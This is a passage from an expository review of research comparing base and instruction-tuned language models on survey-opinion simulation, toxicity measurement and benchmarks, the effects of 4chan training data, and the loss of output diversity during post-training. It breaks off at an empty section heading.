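Occhipinti and colleagues found that much of the apparent resemblance in these figures between base models' ratings and those of older White graduates came from the way the data were collected. Fewer Black and Asian people had rated each text, and often only one had. A single rating puts the whole group at one point on the scale, which is hard to match for a model that spreads its probability widely.

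When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The gaps also largely closed when they checked only whether the model's most probable rating matched the group's most common one. The tuned models' racial gaps remained in both checks. The raw scores therefore overstate the evidence that base models favour a particular demographic group, while the evidence about tuned models is stronger.

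Base models were so sensitive to these checks because they spread probability almost evenly across the answer options. Occhipinti and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when every option is equally likely. Base models averaged 0.919 and tuned models averaged 0.274.

The researchers then added a profile to the prompt, such as a line saying the model was White or between 35 and 39 years old. If base models are mixtures of authors, this should move their answers towards the group described, and it did for 10 of the 11 base models. The average gain was only 0.014, but the models' top choices also matched the group's more often, so the profile did more than reshape a flat distribution. Of the 12 tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. On offensiveness, giving tuned models a Black profile moved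 their answers further from those of Black raters, partly because the models exaggerated how much those raters differ from others.

The base models' improvement is only weak evidence that they capture each group's opinions. Without a profile, they rated the Reddit comments as more offensive than people did, and most profiles lowered the ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general. Comparing profiles is more informative. Black raters found the comments more offensive than White raters did, by 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the base models' ratings under the two profiles differed by about 0.075 in the same direction. But Black raters also found the emails more polite than White raters did, by 0.029, and the base models' ratings differed by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

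### Measuring spread across simulated people

The flatness of a model's probabilities on one question is different from the variety of answers among many simulated people. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured that variety with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The test used 10,000 pairs, each made up of a real respondent from one of twelve countries and one of six questions. The questions included how important family is, how much confidence people have in their government, and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

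For each respondent, the model received a persona of about 60 words based on that person's survey data. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man who is Roman Catholic, strongly traditional and generally trusting. The model then gave a single number as that person's answer, and Ziaei calculated the dispersion ratio:

dispersion ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

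A ratio of 1 means the simulated people disagree as much as the real ones. A ratio of 0.5 means their answers have half the standard deviation of real people's answers, and therefore a quarter of the variance. Ziaei calculated the ratio separately for each question in each country and averaged the results.

The table follows one model from pretraining to the finished assistant, starting with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and continuing with the three stages of Tülu 3 70B, which is built on that base. The error is the average number of scale points between the model's answer and the respondent's. The last column is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, so lower is better.

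| Stage | Dispersion ratio | Exact matches | Average error | Distance from people's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Final model | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.93 | 0.69 |

SFT removed about half of the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. DPO restored a little of the spread, and the last stage of reinforcement learning removed most of what DPO had restored. The spread shrank most outside the rich Western countries. For Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, the ratio fell from 1.21 in the base model to 0.81 after SFT. For the other seven countries, it fell from 1.22 to 0.43.

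Ziaei used greedy decoding. To check whether this caused the tuned models' narrow spread, the study repeated the test at temperatures up to 1 with two models that had received further training on survey answers. The ratio for the Tülu version rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and only 3.7% of its answers changed. The ratio for a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Sampling made little difference because these models assigned nearly all their probability to one answer per persona. The study did not run this test on the base model, whose flatter probabilities would probably make it much more sensitive to temperature.

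Other predictors also produce ratios below 1. Someone guessing each person's answer from a short description will tend to choose the typical one, so the guesses will vary less than the answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, on a Taiwanese election survey. Its ratio was 0.72, while three tuned language models with no training on the survey had ratios between 0.67 and 0.85.

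The base model's dispersion ratio of 1.22 is unusual, since other recent results also show models' answers varying less than people's. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), general-purpose models that ranked among the leaders kept between 0.53 and 0.70 of the human standard deviation. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini kept about a quarter of the variance on two questions about vaccines, which is a dispersion ratio of about 0.5. A conventional predictor also narrowed the spread.

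### Extreme opinions or noise

The salient-authors hypothesis predicts a ratio above 1 if striking writers gain influence without taking over completely, but careless answering would also produce one. The base model matched 50.3% of respondents' answers, while giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6%. Its average error was also the largest of the four stages, so its wrong answers tended to be further off.

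A model can represent a population well and still be wrong about individual members, so neither figure proves that the answers were noise. Suppose that 60% of people choose the first of four options, 20% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth. The table compares two ways of predicting their choices.

| Prediction | Exact matches | Average error | Dispersion ratio | Distance from people's distribution |
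|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 60% | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| People's real answers, randomly reassigned | 42.5% | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

The reassigned answers reproduce the population perfectly but do worse on individuals. The base model's results are partly similar. Its error was larger than that of the tuned stages, but its distribution was the closest to people's of all the models Ziaei tested. The margins of error overlap, however.

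A model that reproduced the population's answers would have a dispersion ratio of 1, but a model can exceed that by answering at random where people mostly agree. For example, the survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Nigerian answers average 2.23, with a standard deviation of 1.99. Random whole numbers from 1 to 10 would average 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.87, so the dispersion ratio would be 2.87/1.99, or 1.44. A tenth of the simulated Nigerians would choose 10, so a model with no information about the question would appear to contain many people with extreme views.

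As with the personality scores, greedy decoding can also make a model look extreme. Suppose half of the personas describe a group in which 40% of people answer 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 3 to 8. The other half describe a group with the same spread, except that the 40% answer 10 instead of 1. The standard deviation of the whole population's answers is about 3.1. Under greedy decoding, a perfect model would answer 1 for every persona in the first half and 10 for every persona in the second. Its answers would have a standard deviation of 4.5, giving a ratio of 1.43 to the population's.

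The base model's answers also varied more than the personas justify, which is another reason to suspect noise. Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, so all the variation within a country has to come from differences between personas. But Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor, which gives the average answer for each persona, would have a ratio of only 0.31, meaning that the personas explain about a tenth of the variance in people's answers. The base model varied about four times as much as that predictor. If its probabilities were nearly equal across answers, small changes in a persona's wording could have changed its answer.

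Base models do spread their answers almost evenly in other settings. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to each of 30 whole numbers when choosing one. In the base version of OLMo 2 7B, the most likely number had a probability of only 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if all were equally likely. An 8-billion-parameter relative of the Llama model in the survey study was also close to even. Choosing a number differs from expressing an opinion, but a model that barely favours one option over another will produce a wide spread of answers in both cases.

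Noise therefore explains the excess spread better than extreme opinions do, though other explanations are possible. To test this, researchers would have to sample the base model repeatedly at temperature 1 and compare the share of its answers at each end of the scale with the share of people's. The 1.22 figure also comes from a single base model, six questions and one form of persona prompt, all in English. A different base model could well have a ratio below 1.

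### Where people agree and where they disagree

A wider range of base models appears in *SIMBENCH*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), which combines 20 collections of human answers to questions about opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality and general knowledge. The 45 models had to predict how a group, such as American workers on a crowdsourcing site, would divide over the options. The score compares the model's error with that of an even guess, which gives every option the same probability:

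score = 100 × (1 − model's error / average error of an even guess)

The error is the share of a model's probability that would have to move between answers to match how people answered. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that does no better than giving every answer equal probability scores 0. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, whose dispersion ratio was 1.22, scored only 1.2. The prompts differed from those in the survey study, but this result also suggests that much of that model's spread was uninformative. Its instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest overall, at 40.8.

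These averages combine questions on which people nearly all agree with questions that divide them. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers and compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Where people agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit fell steadily as disagreement increased. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, or a split of roughly 76% to 24% on a two-option question, and the base models scored higher on the most divided questions.

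Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that base models preserve the diversity of human opinion. That may be partly true, but an even guess would produce a similar pattern. Suppose an even guess has an average error of 0.25 across a set of questions. On a question that divides people 55% to 45%, its error is 0.05 and it scores 80. On one that divides them 95% to 5%, its error is 0.45 and it scores −80. A base model with flat probabilities will therefore do well on divided questions, even if its probabilities are just as flat on questions where most people agree. The better base models must have learned something about people's opinions, since they scored above the 0 that an even guess gets overall, but they closed only about a sixth of the gap between an even guess and a perfect prediction.

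The researchers took base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked tuned models to write out percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another. They did this because tuned models did far worse when judged by their letter probabilities, often scoring well below 0. A tuned model may therefore be able to describe a disagreement that its own answers would never show. Judging both kinds of model by letter probabilities would have favoured the base models much more.

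In a statistical analysis, Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning lowered scores by 1.7 points by making predictions less varied, but raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, probably including better handling of the instructions. So a base model can have a more realistic spread of predictions than its tuned version and still be worse at predicting a population.

### What kind of average a base model is

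These results don't fit the idea that a base model answers like a single averaged author, because base models' answers vary widely. The centre of those answers also differs from the centre of public opinion. Some of that difference probably reflects who writes online and which text developers keep for training, but spreading probability almost evenly across the answer options would also shift the centre.

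Suppose that 70% of people choose the first of four options, 20% the second, 7% the third and 3% the fourth. Their average answer is 1.43. A model whose probabilities lie halfway between theirs and an even 25% for each option would average 1.97, with a dispersion ratio of 1.45. Its average would be closer to the middle of the scale, which looks bland, but 14% of its answers would be at the far end instead of 3%, which looks extreme. Incomplete knowledge can produce both effects at once, even if the model doesn't average authors' views and no author is overrepresented.

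## When a base model turns hostile

Hostile text provides the best available test of the salient-authors hypothesis, which predicts that a model will be hostile more often than the text it learned from. Hostile text is harder to produce by accident than a wide spread of survey answers, which can come from noise as easily as from extreme opinions. Researchers have also scored large amounts of hostile text in both training data and models' output.

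### Scoring toxicity

Most studies measure toxicity with Perspective, the Google classifier that produced the earlier figures on toxic Reddit comments. It scores a short text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

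*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Scores on that scale overstate the probability when toxic text is rare. Suppose only 4% of a collection is toxic. A score of 0.5 means the text is as typical of harmless comments as of toxic ones, so the probability that it is toxic is still 4%. A score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to only 27%. Many of the "toxic" texts in a mostly harmless collection could therefore be false alarms.

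Perspective also ignores context, so it can misclassify a reply that condemns an insult as an attack. Hartmann and colleagues list other known errors. An early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later research found that the classifier overrates the toxicity of African American English and misses politely worded hatred. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English. The classifier may also be less accurate on machine-written text. When Gehman and colleagues checked its scores by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output.

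Jigsaw has retrained the classifier several times, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts first scored in 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. Toxicity rates from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescores the texts together. Rescoring will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the classifier's last day.

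### The worst of 25

Those prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which became the standard test of whether a model produces toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Five early models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, using top-p sampling at 0.9.

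The study reports two measures. The expected maximum is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2, including a test with no prompt.

| Prompt | Expected maximum | At least one toxic text in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
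| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-2 responds to half of all harmless prompts with abuse. But both measures depend on the worst of 25 texts. If each text has a probability p of being toxic, the probability that at least one of n texts is toxic is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs are toxic, at least one of 25 is toxic 22% of the time.

| Toxic share of single texts | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 | At least one in 1,000 |
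|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99% |
| 4% | 64% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

The expected maximum also rises with the number of samples. Suppose that 98% of a model's texts score 0.05 and the other 2% score 0.8. The average score is 0.065, but the expected maximum is 0.35 for 25 texts and 0.70 for 100.

The formula also works in reverse. For unprompted GPT-2, a 33% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 means that about 1.6% of single texts were toxic. For non-toxic prompts, the 48% figure implies an average of at least 2.6%. The average could be higher because some prompts are riskier than others, and a very risky prompt counts only once however many toxic texts it produces.

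*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) directly measured how often a single text was toxic. The same small GPT-2 wrote one continuation per prompt, and 4.2% were toxic. If every prompt had carried that risk, 66% of prompts would have produced at least one toxic text in 25. The original study found 48%, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, though the newer study used a later version of the classifier and may have included some toxic prompts.

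Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five models to write at least one text scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Most of these prompts either were toxic themselves or contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". If the mixture-of-authors hypothesis is right, a quotation mark should matter because the next words probably belong to a different speaker.

A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to care about the worst of many texts. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for most applications. But the worst of 25 texts is a poor guide to how a base model usually writes, and single texts from early base models were rarely toxic.

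### Output compared with training data

Gehman and colleagues also scored the documents GPT-2 had trained on and found that 4.3% were toxic, compared with 1.6% of the texts it generated without a prompt. However, the documents were much longer than these 20-token texts, and a longer text has more chances to include something offensive.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents only. Its chance of writing at least one toxic text in 25 without a prompt rose from 33% to 93%. A 93% chance in 25 texts corresponds to about 10% of single texts being toxic, even though all the documents in the further training were. A toxic document evidently contains many harmless passages, so the share of toxic documents in the training data is a poor benchmark for short outputs.

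*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) compares texts of more similar length, up to 200 tokens each, and suggests the opposite, that GPT-2 may amplify the toxicity in its training text. That text had an average toxicity score of 0.133, and the model's output scored much higher. But GPT-2 was continuing prompts for short stories, and fiction probably contains more threats and insults than the average web page.

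The same paper found that GPT-2's token probabilities were flatter than the frequencies in the corpus. A model with this fault uses rare words, including offensive ones, too often, so it can sound more hostile even if it gives hostile authors no extra weight. The base models that spread their survey answers too evenly had a similar fault.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher, found that the model's unprompted text was slightly less toxic than its training data. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that models amplify the toxicity in their training data.

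### Hostile and harmless prompts

A base model can turn hostile when its prompt is hostile. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven models prompts from DecodingTrust, a collection of toxic and harmless openings for testing models. The table shows the results for two base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, harmless prompts |
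|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Two other base models, Gemma 7B and Bloom 7B, also had toxicity probabilities above 95% on toxic prompts. On harmless prompts, the probability was 21% for Gemma and 10% for Bloom. The models usually continued with the same kind of toxicity as the prompt, such as sexual language after sexual language or more insults after an insult. Instruction tuning reduced toxicity on both kinds of prompt, but the tuned models still often continued toxic prompts with toxic text.

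These percentages make more sense as the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text, which is what the same term means in RealToxicityPrompts. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu describe them as average toxicity scores, but an average can't be higher than the expected maximum, and 98.8% is well above 0.84. If each prompt had 25 continuations, 20.3% could correspond to as few as 0.9% of individual texts being toxic, and 98.8% to as few as 16%. The large difference between hostile and harmless prompts would remain, but a base model's typical response to a hostile prompt might not be toxic.

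A model that imitates a mixture of authors should continue a hostile opening with more hostility if people who begin a text with abuse tend to continue with it. In RealToxicityPrompts they apparently don't, since the toxicity of the first and second halves of the human-written sentences was slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.08). *GLaM* found that the model's toxicity rose closely with the prompt's, and relates this to the common observation that prompts sometimes influence large models too strongly.

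But the way researchers selected the sentences can produce this negative correlation. Suppose that each half of a sentence is toxic 2% of the time, and that a toxic first half is followed by a toxic second half 20% of the time. A harmless first half is then followed by a toxic second half only 1.6% of the time. If researchers add toxic sentences until 50% of their sample has at least one toxic half, a toxic second half still follows 20% of toxic first halves, but it now follows 31% of harmless ones, because many sentences with harmless first halves were selected for their toxic second halves. We therefore can't use the human halves in RealToxicityPrompts to determine how often a model ought to continue in a hostile tone.

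A polite context can have the reverse effect. Larger versions of Gopher responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text than smaller versions did. *Scaling Language Models* also describes a test in which the prompt introduced a conversation partner who was to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive", and toxicity no longer increased with size. The larger models could evidently follow either kind of context more closely, which would be hard to explain if hostile authors simply dominated them.

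### Adding 4chan to the training data

*OPT* (2022), Meta's report on a large base model, found that the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. It gives unmoderated social media text in the training data as a likely cause. But the three models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such text directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from the filtered web corpus C4, and added enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random seeds, then scored its continuations of 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Scores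 run from 0 to 100.

When 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, the base model's score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on Toxigen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan share alone doesn't explain increases this large. If the model had written as a 4chan poster 10% of the time, and every one of those texts had scored 100, the scores would have reached only about 47 and 38. Real 4chan posts are also milder than that. The posts came from a dataset of 134.5 million messages from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, and *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which describes the dataset, reports that 37% of them scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

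The calculation assumes that the prompts are equally typical of C4 and 4chan, but many of them were offensive or about minorities, so the result supports the salient-authors hypothesis less than it first appears to. Suppose that 4chan-style continuations score 80 on average. To reach 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, the model would have to give 4chan authors a weight of about 31%. Bayes's rule gives them that weight if the prompts are about four times as common in 4chan text as in C4, which seems plausible for openings chosen partly for their toxicity. 4chan posts are also short, so 4chan's 10% of the tokens may supply well over 10% of the openings the model learns from.

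The increase is therefore out of proportion to the amount of 4chan text, but it may be in proportion to how often 4chan users would write such prompts. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by letting the models write without a prompt and checking whether more than the expected share of the texts resembled 4chan posts. Toxicity scores alone would not be enough, since most 4chan posts score below 0.5. They are also a poor measure of extreme opinion, because a calm argument for expelling a minority may score low and a friendly message full of swearing may score high. The problem is worse with Toxigen, because most of its hateful statements avoid slurs and Perspective often misses such statements.

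The added 4chan text also made toxicity easier to remove. The table compares the models trained with and without that text after several treatments. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text.

| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
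| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

After every treatment, the model that had trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one that hadn't. Weak steering barely reduced its ability to predict ordinary web text, but strong steering reduced it more. Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

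Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text learns to represent toxicity more separately from other concepts. They found that simple classifiers could distinguish toxic from harmless statements somewhat more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of a clean model. When instructed to be respectful, the model trained on 4chan was also milder than the clean one, which would be unlikely if the posts had merely made a single blended voice angrier. This fits a model that has learned hostile writing as a distinct voice, which a prompt can bring out or suppress. In some models, narrow fine-tuning can also bring it out.

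## How much variety fine-tuning removes

A base model can write as a ranter, a columnist or a textbook, but users of a finished assistant often notice that its answers sound alike. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an influential early description of this change, the writer janus compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned model. When janus repeatedly asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, davinci's answers varied. The fine-tuned model nearly always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it gave many tokens in that reply a probability above 99%.

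janus also asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. It became much less predictable when the prompt looked like a session in the programming language Python, so it could still produce a fairly even distribution in some contexts. Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

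Even when janus changed a few words in the middle of the reply about bugs, the model usually continued in a way that fit the change, then ended with almost the same sentence, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. janus calls such an endpoint an attractor, and found nothing like it in the base model, even at low temperatures. The most extreme example is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that its developers had trained too hard to produce positive text. It ended up describing a wedding party no matter what story it started from.

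janus originally blamed RLHF in the essay's title, but added a correction after learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It reports more collapse in this model than in RLHF models, some of which had less predictable output than base models in some tests. janus also suspects that OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than davinci. So although the essay documents the behavior well, it can't show which kind of training caused it.

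In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF produced less varied output than SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts.

### Wording, meaning and the number of distinct answers

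Researchers measure variety in several ways, and the results can conflict. Suppose a model gives three reasons for changing the clocks: "It gives people more light in the evening", "Workers get extra sun after they finish" and "It saves energy". A measure of wording that counts distinct short sequences of words would class all three as different because they share almost no words, even though the first two make the same point.

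The first two are nearly the same when variety is measured by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The variety of a batch of answers is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs.

Another approach is to estimate how many distinct answers a batch contains. If the answers fall into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

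effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Sixteen answers that split evenly between two ideas have an effective number of 2. If fourteen express one idea and the other two each express a different one, there are three ideas, but the effective number is only 1.6. A version called the Vendi score applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, scaled to add up to 1, so nobody has to sort the answers into groups. Two answers count as 2 if their similarity is 0, and as about 1.2 if it is 0.9.

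### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues used these measures to follow Olmo 3 through its post-training. They tested the base model and 12 post-trained versions, all with 7 billion parameters. Three came from the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through all three stages of post-training. The developers made the other six, called RL-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to the base model.

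The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
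|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The 38-point loss for Instruct after SFT is a net figure, because its developers started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Further SFT on the Instruct data raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, so SFT can evidently add variety as well as remove it.

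Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partial recovery to the data. Only two models wrote the Think line's example answers, while the Instruct examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This is plausible, but the datasets also differed in other ways, such as the Instruct data leaving out the reasoning and including examples of calling software tools. DPO then removed much more variety from the Instruct line, which had more left, and the two lines ended with nearly the same amount.

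Averaged over all tasks, the effective number of different answers in a batch of 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the fine-tuned models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it fell to 1.3, where 1 would mean that all 16 answers were the same.

In stories by the Think line, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone checking two of the fine-tuned model's stories for shared sentences might find few and miss the similarity in content. The base model's low wording score may be partly due to repetition loops within single stories.

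RL-Zero's 93% is less encouraging than it looks, because reinforcement learning alone barely improved these models, and training that changes a model so little is less likely to reduce its variety. The RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They inserted an empty reasoning section to make the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell sharply on mathematics and code, but variety increased only slightly on stories and formatting instructions, and did not recover on the other tasks. Training had therefore narrowed the models' answers whether or not they wrote out their reasoning.

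### Other models and measures

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, from another model family. Liu sampled ten answers per question from each version, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model. Liu estimates that tuning made the answers 2.6 times less diverse.

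The grouping depended on shared pairs of adjacent words, so two paraphrases could count as different answers. On a larger set of 790 questions, this method put all of a tuned model's answers in one group 40% of the time. Grouping by embeddings raised the figure to 79%. The word-based results therefore probably understate how often tuned models repeat themselves. They may also overstate the variety of a base model's answers when it rambles, since irrelevant words make the answers look more different.

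The size of the effect varies greatly between models. With the word-based method, a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a single group of answers on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for a tuned Mistral 7B and 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model. For Zephyr, which is derived from Mistral 7B, the share was 0% before tuning, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

Liu concludes from the Zephyr results that DPO causes the collapse, whereas most of the loss in Olmo 3's Think line came from SFT. The two studies used different training data, which alone may explain the disagreement. Differences in how they measured variety may also contribute. SFT made the Think line's answers more alike in meaning but not in wording, and a method based on shared words could easily miss that.

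The narrowing also depends on what the model is reading. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the median entropy of a tuned Llama 3.1 70B's next-token predictions was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. By the effective-number formula, these values correspond to about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens.

Chat answers may be easier to predict than web pages, so the researchers also compared five tuned models' answers to the same prompts. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers, and even more so when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama was not more certain about its own text. Tuned models apparently keep much of their uncertainty about other people's writing. This fits the finding that chat models produce more varied metaphors when researchers leave out the chat format.

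### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, three from the Tülu project and one from Meta. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly. The tuned models favoured 7, which people also tend to choose, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 slightly more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

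Asking for ten numbers at once made the tuned models look more random than they were. They produced every number about equally often, and at 70 billion parameters some did so more evenly than the base model. But their most common result was a list with no repeats, which should occur only about once in 650 attempts. A truly random list usually has about three repeats. The base models matched the expected pattern of repeats much better.

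West and Potts then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that used the probability of each of the model's moves to choose the best reply. They used the same kind of opponent for hide and seek, in which the model chose a hiding place and the program searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

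| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT version | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO version | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Flat probabilities raise a model's score on these tasks, even if it doesn't understand the game. So, as with the survey answers, the base models' advantage is weak evidence that they produce richer content.

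West and Potts took five four-line poems from each of three models, one of them a base model, on each of four topics, and asked people to compare them in pairs. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34 on average) and were almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, although one of them was the most preferred on its topic. The study is small, with only 15 poems per topic, but it suggests that tuning made the poems somewhat less original and gave them a style that readers liked more.

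### Similarity within and between models

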